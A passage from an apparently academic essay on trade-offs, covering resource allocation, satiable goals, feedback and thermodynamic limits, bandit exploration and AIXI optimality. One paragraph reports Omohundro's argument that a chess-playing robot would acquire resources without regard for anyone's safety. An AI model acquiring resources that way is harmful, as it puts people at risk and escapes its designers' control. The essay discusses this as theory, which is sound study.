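
With an even split, extra money does twice as much good in microphones as in motors, so the builder should move money from motors to microphones until the two returns are equal. Setting 2/√x = 1/√y gives x = 4y, and since the total is 10, the best split is 8 for microphones and 2 for motors.

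The same reasoning applies beyond the square-root example. If one use has a higher marginal return than another, moving a little of the resource to it raises the total, so the original division wasn't the best. This assumes that the resource is divisible, that returns diminish and that every use gets something. If the value were 4x + 2y, the builder should buy only microphones, even though the marginal returns would stay at 4 and 2. If it were x² + y², returns would increase, and the even split would equalise the marginal returns but produce the lowest value, 50, compared with 100 for spending everything on either part.

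Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, derived the same rule for software. Two programs share a fixed amount of space, which is to be divided so that their total running time is as short as possible. A program with more space can store answers instead of working them out again, and in the extreme case it becomes a table of answers. But each addition of space usually saves less time than the last. At the best division, a little more space would save the same amount of time in either program. Omohundro compared this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressures are equal.

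He called the general version the "Resource Balance Principle". At the optimum, a small increase in a resource should add the same expected utility whichever part of the system receives it. The principle covers memory, learning time, the accuracy of calculations, and how a system divides its time between thinking and acting. He also applied it to animals. If larger lungs would help an animal more than a larger heart, it would do better with larger lungs and a smaller heart.

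Omohundro extended the principle to corporations, cities, ecosystems and natural language, where it is harder to apply because the derivation needs a single quantity for judging what every part contributes. For the robot, that quantity is leaks, and for an animal's organs it might be the number of surviving offspring. It isn't clear what it would be for an ecosystem, where a gain for the foxes may be a loss for the rabbits. Even for hearts and lungs, the principle describes only the best division, and we need measurements to find out whether real animals come close to it.

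### When enough is enough

Now suppose the building never has more than twelve leaks a month. Being able to find thirteen is then no better than finding twelve, so all three splits in the table are good enough, as is any other that gives microphones at least 2.73 units. The even split still has worse hearing and better reach than the 8 and 2 split, but the difference no longer affects anything the owner cares about.

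A goal like this is satiable: beyond some point, more makes no difference. If the builder keeps to the four-to-one ratio, the robot needs only 7.2 units to find twelve leaks, so 2.8 units are left over. If the building had up to fourteen leaks, the builder would have to give microphones between 6.76 and 9 units, which leaves much less choice. With fifteen, no split would be enough, and the builder would again have to look for the best one. A satiable goal therefore removes the trade-off only if the agent has enough of the resource to satisfy it.

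The same applies to satiable subgoals. If 6 units are enough to hear every corridor and 3 are enough to reach every room, the builder can meet both subgoals and have one of the 10 units left over. If they take 7 and 5, the builder would need 12 units, so at least one subgoal has to fall short.

A trade-off can also disappear when there is one dominant option, even if goals are insatiable and every unit is in use. Suppose someone invents a wheel that also works as a microphone, so each unit counts in full towards both hearing and reach. Ten units of these wheels would let the robot find up to 4√10 + 2√10 = 19.0 leaks, and no other design would do better on either subgoal. Money is still limited, but spending it on one subgoal no longer takes it away from the other.

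Idle resources are not always slack in this sense. Kirzner describes critics who thought mass unemployment undermined Robbins's definition, because idle people can be put to work on one thing without being taken away from another. The reply was that labour is still scarce relative to what people want, even if not relative to what they can pay for. I think we can accept both points. An economy with idle workers is not on the Pareto front, because it can have more of one thing without less of another, but once everyone is working it still has to choose which things to have more of.

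Uncertainty can also make an agent with a satiable goal act as if the goal were insatiable. Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot built only to play chess would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers were very careful. Winning a game of chess is a satiable goal because a win can't be improved, but until the game is over the robot has only a chance of winning, and more computing power might raise it. An owner who wanted to be as sure as possible of finding all twelve leaks would likewise have a use for the spare 2.8 units.

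### Getting more and dividing it

A person can also deal with a shortage by getting more of the resource. In *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*, Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith discuss how a software assistant should handle conflicting goals. The assistant's user wants to attend a conference in Europe but doesn't have the money. She could make a trade-off by shortening another trip or giving up a new laptop, or she could apply for a travel grant, which might let her do everything.

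Biologists have to separate the same two things, getting resources and dividing them, when they look for trade-offs in animals. A bird can't use the same food both to make eggs and to maintain its own body. We might therefore expect the birds that lay the most eggs to survive the worst, but sometimes they survive better. In 1986 Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained how this can happen with a model in which each individual acquires an amount A and puts a share B of it into reproduction:

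reproduction = B × A

survival = (1 − B) × A

The food a bird puts into reproduction and the food it puts into survival always add up to A, the total it has. A bird with a fixed amount of food can therefore put more into reproduction only by taking the same amount from survival. But some birds find more food than others, and those birds can put more into both.

The leak-finding robots show how misleading this can be. Suppose three builders have 5, 10 and 20 units, and each uses the best split, so their robots have 4, 8 and 16 units of microphones and 1, 2 and 4 units of motors. Each builder has to give up some of one to get more of the other. But someone comparing the finished robots would see that better hearing always comes with better reach, and might conclude that the two don't compete. If all three builders had 10 units and split them differently, the robots with better hearing would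 have worse reach.

When A and B vary independently, we can calculate which pattern will appear:

covariance = b(1 − b) × var(A) − var(B) × (a² + var(A))

Here a and b are the averages of A and B, and var is the variance, a measure of how much individuals differ. A positive covariance means that individuals with more of one trait tend to have more of the other. Suppose the average bird finds 10 units of food and puts half into reproduction, and that var(B) is 0.01. If var(A) is 16, the covariance is 4 − 1.16 = 2.84, and the trade-off is hidden when birds are compared with each other. If var(A) is 1, the covariance is 0.25 − 1.01 = −0.76, and the trade-off is visible, although the trade-off within each bird is the same in both cases.

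A researcher who wants to detect the trade-off therefore has to compare individuals with similar resources, or change how one individual divides what it has. Similarly, a mind that is better than another at everything may just have more memory, time or energy to divide. It might still have been better at one task if it had given up some ability at another.

### Whether abundance would end trade-offs

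If more resources allow more of everything, enough resources might seem to end trade-offs. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a "solved world" in which superintelligence has arrived safely, people use it well and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, most earlier utopias still had scarcity, but the government distributed things fairly.

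Abundance would remove only one of Robbins's conditions, the shortage of means, and only partly. The Economist, in *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left*, calls the label "post-scarcity" slightly misleading, because land and other physical resources would still be limited. Settling space would provide more room, but not an infinite amount. If people stayed on Earth, they might spend much of their new wealth on housing, as people in rich countries do now. Still, a finite supply can be enough if people want a finite amount, just as the robot needed only 7.2 of its 10 units.

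Rank is a harder case because only one person can be a society's best chess player, however rich the society becomes. If every player practises twice as much, the ranking may not change. Economists call things that people value for the status they give "positional goods". The Economist cites Fred Hirsch, who argued in 1977 that as people get richer, such goods make up more of what they want, so they spend more time competing for them and the goods' prices rise. Unique objects also stay scarce, because even an atom-for-atom copy of a painting wouldn't satisfy a collector who wants the one the painter touched.

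Rank is scarce because people compete with each other, but pursuing it also creates trade-offs for each of them. Someone who wants to be the best at both chess and the violin has to divide her practice time, and better teaching machines won't help much if her rivals have them too. Bostrom regards some such competition as a failure of coordination, since everyone would have time for better things if they all agreed to stop. The Economist points out that sport is worth keeping for its own sake. Abundance could still remove many trade-offs for people who don't care about rank or owning originals.

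Immortals would still have to decide how to spend their time. The Economist's review begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who is immortal and has complete control over his virtual world. He works on higher mathematics, then writes operas, and later becomes interested in table legs. He can usually do later whatever he puts off, so choosing mathematics first only delays the operas. But he can't attend two one-time events that happen at the same time, unless he can copy himself. And even a very long life may end. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes Bostrom's utopians as looking for ways to pass the time until the heat death of the universe, when there would be no usable energy left. That is enough time for any list of projects most people could write today, but not for an endless list, and The Economist notes that economists have long believed human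 wants to be unlimited.

People in such a world could also change what they want. Peer gives himself new passions when he is bored, and Arena Magazine describes a "plastic" utopia where people can alter their desires with a thought or a pill. Someone who can't be the best chess player could stop wanting to be, and might then be like Robbins's imaginary creatures, for whom every good is free. After taking the pill, she would have no trade-off between chess and the violin. But she has to decide whether to take it while she still wants to be the best at both, and judged by those desires, taking it means giving up on at least one.

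## Speed, accuracy, energy and robustness in any working system

Even with better microphones and stronger motors, the leak-finding robot would have to stop listening at each pipe and move on. Listening longer makes it less likely to mistake a fan for a leak, but delays the remaining checks. Clocks, cells and thermostats have similar trade-offs, so they are a good test of whether trade-offs come from agency or from the world.

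### Four properties

*Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) sorts trade-offs from biology, engineering and psychology by four properties that matter for any system with a function. Performance is the ability to produce the intended result, and efficiency is the ability to do so with little time, energy, memory or machinery. A robust system keeps performing when parts fail or noise gets in, and a flexible one performs across a wide range of inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

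Listening for leaks sets performance against efficiency. Suppose the robot takes one microphone reading per second, and a leak raises the average reading by 1 unit. Each reading also contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 units. Averaging n readings divides the noise by √n. If the robot reports a leak whenever its average is above the halfway point, it makes fewer mistakes the longer it listens:

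| Listening time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 40% |
| 4 seconds | 31% |
| 16 seconds | 16% |
| 64 seconds | 2% |

With a microphone half as noisy, the robot would get down to 2% in 16 seconds. It could still do better by listening longer, so the quieter microphone eases the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

Many models of decision-making describe people and animals as collecting noisy evidence until they have enough. In *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015) analysed decisions that people made using several senses. The participants balanced speed against accuracy in a way that earned them close to the highest possible reward per unit of time.

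Efficiency also competes with robustness, because a backup component keeps a system running when the original fails but takes energy and materials to build and maintain. Efficiency competes with flexibility too when people practise a skill. An experienced driver hardly has to think about driving, but struggles to adjust in a country where people drive on the other side.

Statisticians face a conflict between performance and robustness when they fit curves to data. A complicated curve can pass close to every point in a sample, but a new sample may give a very different curve. A straight line misses more of the points but changes less from sample to sample, which often makes it better at predicting new data.

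To illustrate the trade-off between performance and flexibility, Del Giudice and Crespi cite a comparison of London taxi drivers, who learn the layout of the whole city, with bus drivers, who follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers did worse at learning new spatial information. Their training may have caused this, although people who become taxi drivers could already differ from those who become bus drivers.

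Robustness and flexibility conflict when a system can't tell noise from new information. Del Giudice and Crespi imagine two military programs that recognise aircraft in pictures. One matches every picture to a model on a fixed list, while the other can add new models to its list. Only the flexible program can discover a secret aircraft, but it may also mistake a familiar aircraft at an odd angle for a new one.

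These conflicts are common, but some can be avoided. Engineers can sometimes rearrange the same components into a more robust design, in which case the old design wasn't on the Pareto front. When information is unreliable, simple rules, such as choosing a restaurant by price alone, can beat complicated calculations, however much computing power is available. Del Giudice and Crespi point out that such rules give up flexibility, because each works well only in certain environments. Statisticians can average many complicated models to get accurate and stable predictions, but fitting them takes more time and memory.

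### Paying for a better choice

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, proposed a formula for a decision-maker that has to pay for working out what to do. It starts with a default policy p₀, which gives the probability of each action before any thought. Processing information changes this to a new policy p, chosen to maximise

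sum over actions of p(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × sum over actions of p(x) × log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the divergence from the default, which measures how much information it takes to change p₀ into p. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Each nat costs 1/β units of utility, so a higher β means cheaper processing. The best policy is

p(x) = p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)) / Z

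where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0, and the default is to choose each half the time:

| β | Chance of the better action | Divergence in nats | Cost | Expected utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

At β = 1, always choosing the better action would take 0.69 nats and leave a net value of 0.31. Choosing at random would be better, because it takes 0 nats and has an expected utility of 0.5. The decision-maker approaches the perfectly rational agent, which always picks the best action, as β grows without limit, and follows its default as β falls to 0.

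The default also matters. If habit already favours the better action 90% of the time, then at β = 1 the best policy chooses it 96% of the time, using only 0.03 nats. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) notes that with an even default, the formula reduces to the logit rule, a standard model of choice in economics.

Ortega and Braun derived a logarithmic measure of the resources needed to narrow down a set of possibilities. They assumed that the amount needed depends only on the probability of the result, that the amounts for successive steps add up, and that less probable results require more. Their physical example is a single gas molecule in a box. Pushing it into half the space fixes one bit and, at a constant temperature, takes at least kT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Setting a coin or a railway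 carriage to one of two positions also fixes one bit but takes far more energy.

The physics therefore sets a minimum energy for processing information, but the amount actually used depends on the machine. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes two readings of the cost term, as a rough stand-in for the resources used in processing generally or as a limit on how much information can reach the part of the system that acts. Ortega and Braun left for later work the question of how their measure relates to the time and memory that programs use. The formula shows how choices would change if processing used resources in this way, but it doesn't show that every computer uses them this way.

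An old objection to theories of this kind is that an agent working out the ideal amount of thinking would have to solve a harder problem than the one it started with, and working out how long to spend on that problem would be harder still. Ortega and Braun reply that the decision-maker needn't reason about its limits. It can try options at random, keep the best one so far, and stop when its resources run out. They compare this to drawing numbered balls from an urn, putting each back and remembering the highest number. Each extra draw adds less on average than the last, and in their example, with a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best number of draws is about 35. They show that β plays much the same role as the number of draws, so their formula can describe a process that has no information about its own resource use.

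### What feedback can't do

The American engineer Hendrik Bode discovered a stricter limit on feedback control. For example, a thermostat might heat or cool a room in proportion to the gap between the room's temperature and the setting. Engineers call that proportion the gain. A high gain almost cancels slow changes, such as the drop in temperature at night. But the heater and the room both take time to warm up, so heat meant to counter a draught can arrive after the draught has stopped.

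For a disturbance of frequency ω, the sensitivity |S(ω)| is the size of the temperature swing with the thermostat divided by its size without the thermostat. A value below 1 means that the thermostat helps, and a value above 1 means that it makes things worse. Bode's result is

integral from 0 to ∞ of ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where the thermostat helps and positive where it does harm, and the two areas have to cancel out.

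Suppose the heating unit and the room each respond with a lag of ten minutes. With a gain of 9, the thermostat shrinks very slow disturbances to a tenth of their size, but it enlarges those that repeat about every 18 minutes by 80%. With a gain of 99, it shrinks very slow disturbances to a hundredth of their size, but it makes those that repeat about every six minutes five times as large.

Del Giudice and Crespi describe a thermostat like this in a room where someone switches another heater on and off every few minutes. They predict "uncontrolled oscillations", which is more than the theorem implies, since a stable system may amplify a disturbance without going out of control. Stein lectured to control engineers on Bode's limits in *Respect the Unstable* (1989). According to *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019), he called the result "conservation of sensitivity dirt", because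 a controller can move the dirt to other frequencies but can't get rid of it.

Chen sets out the theorem's conditions in *2 principles of feedback design*. The system has to be linear and stable both with and without the feedback, and its response has to fall off quickly enough at high frequencies, which the two lags in the example ensure. With only one lag, the integral would be negative, and the thermostat could reduce disturbances at every frequency. If the system is unstable without control, like a broom balanced on someone's palm, the trade-off gets worse, because the harmful area has to be larger than the helpful one. The limit applies only to feedback. A thermostat programmed with the other heater's timetable could turn itself down in advance.

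### What precision costs

Energy is part of the trade-off in living cells. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by sensing whether the concentration of nutrients is rising as it swims. After a lasting rise, its sensors must return to their resting level of activity to detect a further rise. Physicists who modelled the simplest feedback network that can adapt in this way found that it has to use energy continuously, and that its rate of energy use is related to its speed of adaptation and the greatest accuracy it can reach. In an experiment, cells running out of energy in a nutrient-poor medium adapted more slowly but just as accurately, as the model predicted. The relation comes from a model of one type of network, so it may not hold for every sensor.

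Sartori and Tu examine a related conflict in *The free energy cost of reducing noise while maintaining a high sensitivity*. A sensor in thermal equilibrium can't both respond strongly to signals and keep its own random fluctuations low. They show that a bacterium can do both by using energy to stay far from equilibrium. The bacterium then has less energy left for swimming or growing.

Barato and Seifert (2015), in *Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation for Biomolecular Processes*, proposed a minimum energy cost for precision. Their simplest example works like a molecular motor, a protein that walks along a track inside a cell. The motor jumps forward at rate k⁺ and backward at rate k⁻, so the distance it covers in a time t varies at random. Its relative uncertainty ε is the standard deviation of that distance divided by the average distance:

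ε² = (k⁺ + k⁻) / [(k⁺ − k⁻)² × t]

A chemical reaction drives the motor with an energy A per step. The larger A is, the rarer backward jumps become, since k⁺/k⁻ = e^(A/kT). The average energy used is A times the average number of net steps, or A × (k⁺ − k⁻) × t. Multiplying this by ε² gives

energy × ε² = A × coth(A/2kT) ≥ 2kT

The time has cancelled out. For an uncertainty of 1%, ε² is 0.0001, so the motor has to use at least 20,000 kT of energy, however long it takes.

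Getting close to that minimum is slow. If A is 20 kT, the motor almost never jumps backward and reaches 1% uncertainty after about 10,000 jumps, using 200,000 kT. If A is only 0.1 kT, the motor uses little more than 20,000 kT to reach the same uncertainty, but it needs about four million jumps, many of them backward. A cell could save about 90% of the energy by waiting 400 times as long, assuming that the jumps come at the same rate in both cases.

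Barato and Seifert proved their bound for systems close to equilibrium and for single cycles of reactions. They checked several more complicated networks numerically and conjectured that the bound holds generally. *Stochastic thermodynamics* (Seifert, 2017) presents later results that prove and extend the bound. These results apply to Markov processes, in which the probability of the next change depends only on the current state.

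The bound of 2kT/ε² doesn't hold for every device. *Classical pendulum clocks break the thermodynamic uncertainty relation* (2021) gives one exception. A pendulum's momentum keeps it swinging regularly, whereas the motor protein has no such help against random jolts. *A Quantum Mechanical Pendulum Clock* (2025) found that a quantum version can also beat the bound. *Precision is not limited by the second law of thermodynamics* (2024) describes certain quantum clocks that do better than the usual limit, although a clock still needs to produce some entropy with each tick. Izumida's *Universal Thermodynamic Law Governing Stochastic Pendulum Clocks* (2026) proposes a different relation between precision and entropy for pendulum clocks. The energy needed for a given precision therefore depends on the mechanism.

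### Limits without agents

None of these derivations assumes an agent. A chemical reaction pushes the motor protein forward, and the bound is the same whether or not anyone cares where the protein goes. The thermostat isn't an agent by the causal test, but Bode's integral still applies to it if it meets the integral's conditions.

Replacing an agent with a program that only gives answers doesn't remove the trade-off between speed and accuracy. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) describes MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infections. If a test needed 48 hours to confirm an infection, MYCIN couldn't reach a decision before then, while a doctor often had to act on early signs of bacterial growth. The robot's door program, which estimates whether a door is open, could also give a quick answer from one blurred image or a better one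 from twenty.

Whether a limit applies to a predictor depends on features such as noise, delay and feedback, any of which a system can have with or without goals. For example, Bode's integral doesn't apply to a program that makes one forecast and never receives feedback.

One reply is that this shows only limits, not trade-offs, because nothing is better or worse for a system without a purpose. I think this is right as far as it goes. An enzyme left over in a test tube may obey the thermodynamic bound, but nobody loses anything if its output is irregular. Del Giudice and Crespi themselves call performance "meaningless" without reference to a function. Ortega and Braun's formula has the same consequence, because if both actions have the same utility, the best policy at any positive β is to stay with the default, which incurs no penalty.

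But a thing can have a function without being an agent. A calculator's function comes from the people who make and use it, and a heart's comes from natural selection. In either case we can say what it means to do the job better, faster or with less energy, and those are the measures a trade-off needs. The reply therefore works only for a system that has no function for anyone, including itself. Few people would have a reason to build such a mind, and anyone who relied on its answers would give it a function.

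### Whether there are exactly four dilemmas

*The Four Axiomatic Dilemmas* describes its four supposedly universal trade-offs as choices. A system must divide energy between upkeep and growth, and prioritize either its parts or the whole. It must also choose between using stored information, which takes few resources, and gathering new information, which takes many, and between central and local control. The essay applies these trade-offs to viruses but not to hurricanes, which have no goals.

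The choice about how to use energy has the best support in physics. By the second law of thermodynamics, a system has to keep using energy to stay ordered, and it can't also use that energy to grow. The two uses conflict only if growth is one of the system's goals and there isn't enough energy for both. The leak-finding robot's subgoals likewise stopped conflicting once the owner had enough money.

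The trade-off between using stored information and gathering new information has partial support, because sensing uses energy, as *E. coli* shows. But no law of physics requires gathering new information to use more energy than storing it. A robot might use less energy looking at a door than keeping a detailed record of when people usually open it.

Physics gives less support to the other two trade-offs, between parts and whole and between central and local control. For the first, the essay cites the Price equation, which splits evolutionary change into change within groups and change between groups. The equation holds whether these work against each other or together, and the essay says only that they "often" conflict. In cancer, a cell multiplies at the expense of the body, but a thermostat's sensor has no interests that could conflict with the thermostat's. The essay describes the choice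 between central and local control only for systems with several components, so a system with nothing to coordinate wouldn't face it.

The essay argues only briefly that its list is complete. It claims that three other candidates (security against freedom, stability against innovation, and the short term against the long term) reduce to the original four, but shows how for only the first two. It then concludes that the four "appear to span the constraint space", which is weaker than the "exactly four" it starts with. Fitting a few candidates into a scheme doesn't prove that every other candidate will fit.

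Bode's integral looks like a counterexample to the claim that the four dilemmas cover every trade-off. A thermostat that works by feedback and meets the theorem's conditions can get better at countering slow disturbances only by getting worse at countering some faster ones, even if it has unlimited energy, a perfect sensor, a single controller and no parts with interests of their own. Broadening one of the dilemmas could cover this case, but if the categories can stretch to fit any trade-off, it means little that there are four of them. Del Giudice and Crespi also list four, but they say their list may not be exhaustive and encourage other researchers to extend it.

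## Acting without knowing the world

Suppose the leak-finding robot had a computer that was infinitely fast and used no energy. It could work out what to do without using any time or battery charge. But it still wouldn't know which pipes were leaking until it had listened to them, and it couldn't check one pipe while listening to another.

### What it costs to find out

Statisticians model this problem as a choice between slot machines, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. Playing the machine that looks best so far is exploitation, and playing another to learn more about it is exploration. The player can use only one machine at a time, so exploring means giving up a turn on the machine that looks best. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, mention an application in medicine, where doctors treat a long series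 of patients while finding out which treatment works best. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, quote Peter Whittle's story that Allied analysts found the problem so exhausting that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as sabotage.

Suppose there are two machines, one paying 60% of the time and the other 50%. A player who knew this would always play the first. Regret is the expected number of payouts a player loses compared with that, which is 0.1 for each trial on the worse machine. Lai and Robbins proved that, for a large number of trials n, regret must grow at least as fast as

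(0.6 − 0.5) / D × ln n

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence an average trial on the worse machine gives that its payout rate is 50% and not 60%:

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204

The loss therefore grows like 4.9 times the natural logarithm of n. Over 10,000 trials, the player loses about 45 payouts by playing the worse machine about 450 times. Over a million trials, the loss is only about 68 payouts, because the player needs to check the worse machine less and less often.

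The proof compares this world with another in which the second machine pays slightly more than 60% and is the better one. In that other world, m trials on the second machine have a probability of roughly e^(−0.0204m) of giving results typical of a 50% machine. Suppose the player gives it only 225 of the n = 10,000 trials, half of what the bound requires. The player then has about a 1% chance, or 1/√n, of seeing the same poor results in the other world and neglecting the best machine for nearly all n trials. Regret there would grow roughly like n × 1/√n = √n, much faster than a logarithm. A player who wants low regret in both worlds has to keep testing the machine that looks worse.

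The bound is asymptotic (it describes the limit as n grows), so 45 payouts is a guide to the loss over 10,000 trials, not a guaranteed minimum. It also covers only rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n, whatever the machines' payout rates. Later work, such as *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), calls these rules "consistent". Always playing the first machine is not consistent, because although it has no regret if that machine is the better one, it loses 1,000 payouts over 10,000 trials if that machine is the worse one. Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011), in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, found that no logarithmic bound holds in general under a weaker condition, Hannan consistency, which requires only that average regret per trial shrink to zero.

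The bound depends on what the player knows but not on the player's computing power, so even an infinite computer wouldn't change it. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the result so that D depends on which payout rates the player considers possible for each machine. If the player already knows that the second machine's payout rate can't exceed 55%, there is no possible world in which it beats a 60% machine. D is then infinite and the bound falls to zero.

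Agents can learn to explore without a separate goal such as curiosity. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that agents trained only to maximise reward learned to explore when their environments had recurring patterns and they could remember earlier attempts. However, exploring isn't always worthwhile. In the model in *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026), the best rate of exploration rises with the distance to a hidden reward, then drops suddenly to zero at a critical distance. Beyond that distance, an agent does best by giving up any chance of reaching the reward.

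### An agent with unlimited computation

Slot machines are a very simple world. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealised agent for any world that a computer program could generate. AIXI starts with a prior, a set of weights for how likely each world is before any evidence. The shorter the shortest program that generates a world, the more weight that world gets. AIXI then follows the policy π that maximises

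sum over environments ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν)

where w(ν) is the environment's weight and V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect there, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises this from rewards to many other utility functions. Nobody could build AIXI, because, as *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes, no computer can calculate either its prior or its choices. It is useful here because any trade-off it faces must have a source other than limited computation.

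AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over the prior, although other agents may do better in particular environments (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). A simplified example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how this can happen.

An agent has two buttons. The first always pays 0.5. The second may pay nothing forever, or it may pay 1 at every step after some unknown starting point. The agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the second button will never pay and a 1/4 chance that it pays from the start, with the rest spread over later starting points. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and the scale is such that receiving 0.5 at every step is worth 0.5. Trying the second button once, right at the start, is worth

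0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is better than 0.5, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the button will never pay is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.455

Since this is less than 0.5, the agent stops trying. If the button starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will keep getting half the reward it could have had. More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent has already done the calculation correctly.

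### Which guarantees are possible

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two senses in which an agent could eventually do as well as possible in every computable world. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent gets ever closer to the best value achievable from its current situation. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent does so on average over its life, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal, as Hutter had conjectured it was, because it stops exploring in some environments.

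Lattimore and Hutter first proved that the strong version is impossible under any computable way of discounting later rewards. In their proof, an agent chooses between "up", which gives a reward of 0.5, and "down", which gives none. To become optimal, it must at some point stop making long runs of "down". A second world is identical except that, after a long enough run of "down" past that point, every further "down" gives a reward of 1. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it never makes the run. It gets at most 0.5, while always choosing "down" would be worth at least 0.75.

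They also showed that no computable agent without randomness can achieve even the weak version. A computable world can run the agent's program, predict its next action and give a reward only if the agent does something else. An incomputable agent can achieve the weak version if, as in the button example, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. It acts as if it were in the first world on a list that fits what it has seen, and explores at random in bursts that become rarer and longer. But even an incomputable agent may be unable to achieve the weak version if it looks further ahead as it gets older. A reward may lie behind a run of bad actions as long as the agent's whole life so far, and an agent that keeps trying such runs uses too much of its life on them to be optimal on average.

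The strong version is impossible only if the agent has no randomness, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2019. A randomised agent can explore with probability 1/t at step t. That probability falls to zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and its exploration fades because it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly optimal with probability 1 in every computable world, as long as it doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Inq still loses reward whenever it explores, though the loss shrinks over time.

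### Traps

These definitions compare an agent with the best it could do from where it is now. An agent that enters what Lattimore and Hutter call "hell", a state with terrible rewards and no way out, counts as optimal from then on because no other policy would do better there.

In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues studied agents that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable world. They proved that if such an agent's true world offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever, then with probability 1 the agent will either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. For strongly optimal agents, the result covers opportunities for destruction that keep recurring, however rarely, but for weakly optimal agents it covers only those that stay frequent.

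The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent has to keep trying everything. If it tried some course of action only a hundred times, it would be ignoring a possible world in which the hundred-and-first try leads to maximal rewards forever. That world is computable and fits everything the agent has seen, so an agent that must be optimal everywhere can't ignore it. Some of the things it tries are dangerous. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Its chance of surviving forever is zero unless it loses the opportunity to destroy itself.

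Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because they think an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability first. This is often plausible, but a robot with enough backup copies might be impossible to destroy without being any less capable. Cohen and colleagues accept that an agent might become unable to destroy itself for reasons other than incapacity.

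One author wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. The theorem applies to a child who insists on finding out, not to one who stays on the ground and accepts that he may be wrong. AIXI may make the same choice as the second child and stop exploring when the risk isn't worth it. In a world with traps, an agent can't both rule out every missed opportunity and stay safe, even with unlimited computing power.

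An agent can avoid discovering traps by experiment if it gets help from someone who already knows how to avoid them. The 2020 paper also describes Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help goes to zero. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an algorithm must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But the paper's algorithm needs help less and less often if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn.

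### Every policy on the front

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, compared policies by their performance in each computable environment separately. They proved that no policy dominates any other, so every policy is on the Pareto front, including one that makes a robot spin on the spot forever. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the theorem to policies that involve chance.

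Searching carefully for leaks doesn't dominate spinning, because spinning does better in at least one environment. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that leads up to the first situation where the two policies act differently, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the robot spins and 0 forever if it doesn't. The same construction works for any policy.

The theorem mainly shows that Pareto optimality is a weak standard when the list of environments includes absurd ones. AIXI weights the environments, much as the office robot weighted parcels and maps. But the weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and Leike and Hutter found weights that make AIXI behave very badly. One set gives a high probability to a world where the agent gets no more reward once it departs from some fixed policy. As long as AIXI follows the policy, its observations fit this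 world perfectly, so it never learns that departing wouldn't end its rewards. It departs only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy. Leike and Hutter regard such weights as unnatural, but nobody has found a way to single out the natural ones.

In this comparison, the ideal point is the best possible reward in every environment at once. No policy reaches it, because one environment can reward an action that another punishes. But the robot is in only one of these environments, and the others count only because it doesn't know which. If it finds out, only the reward in its own environment counts, and the best policy for that environment reaches the ideal point.

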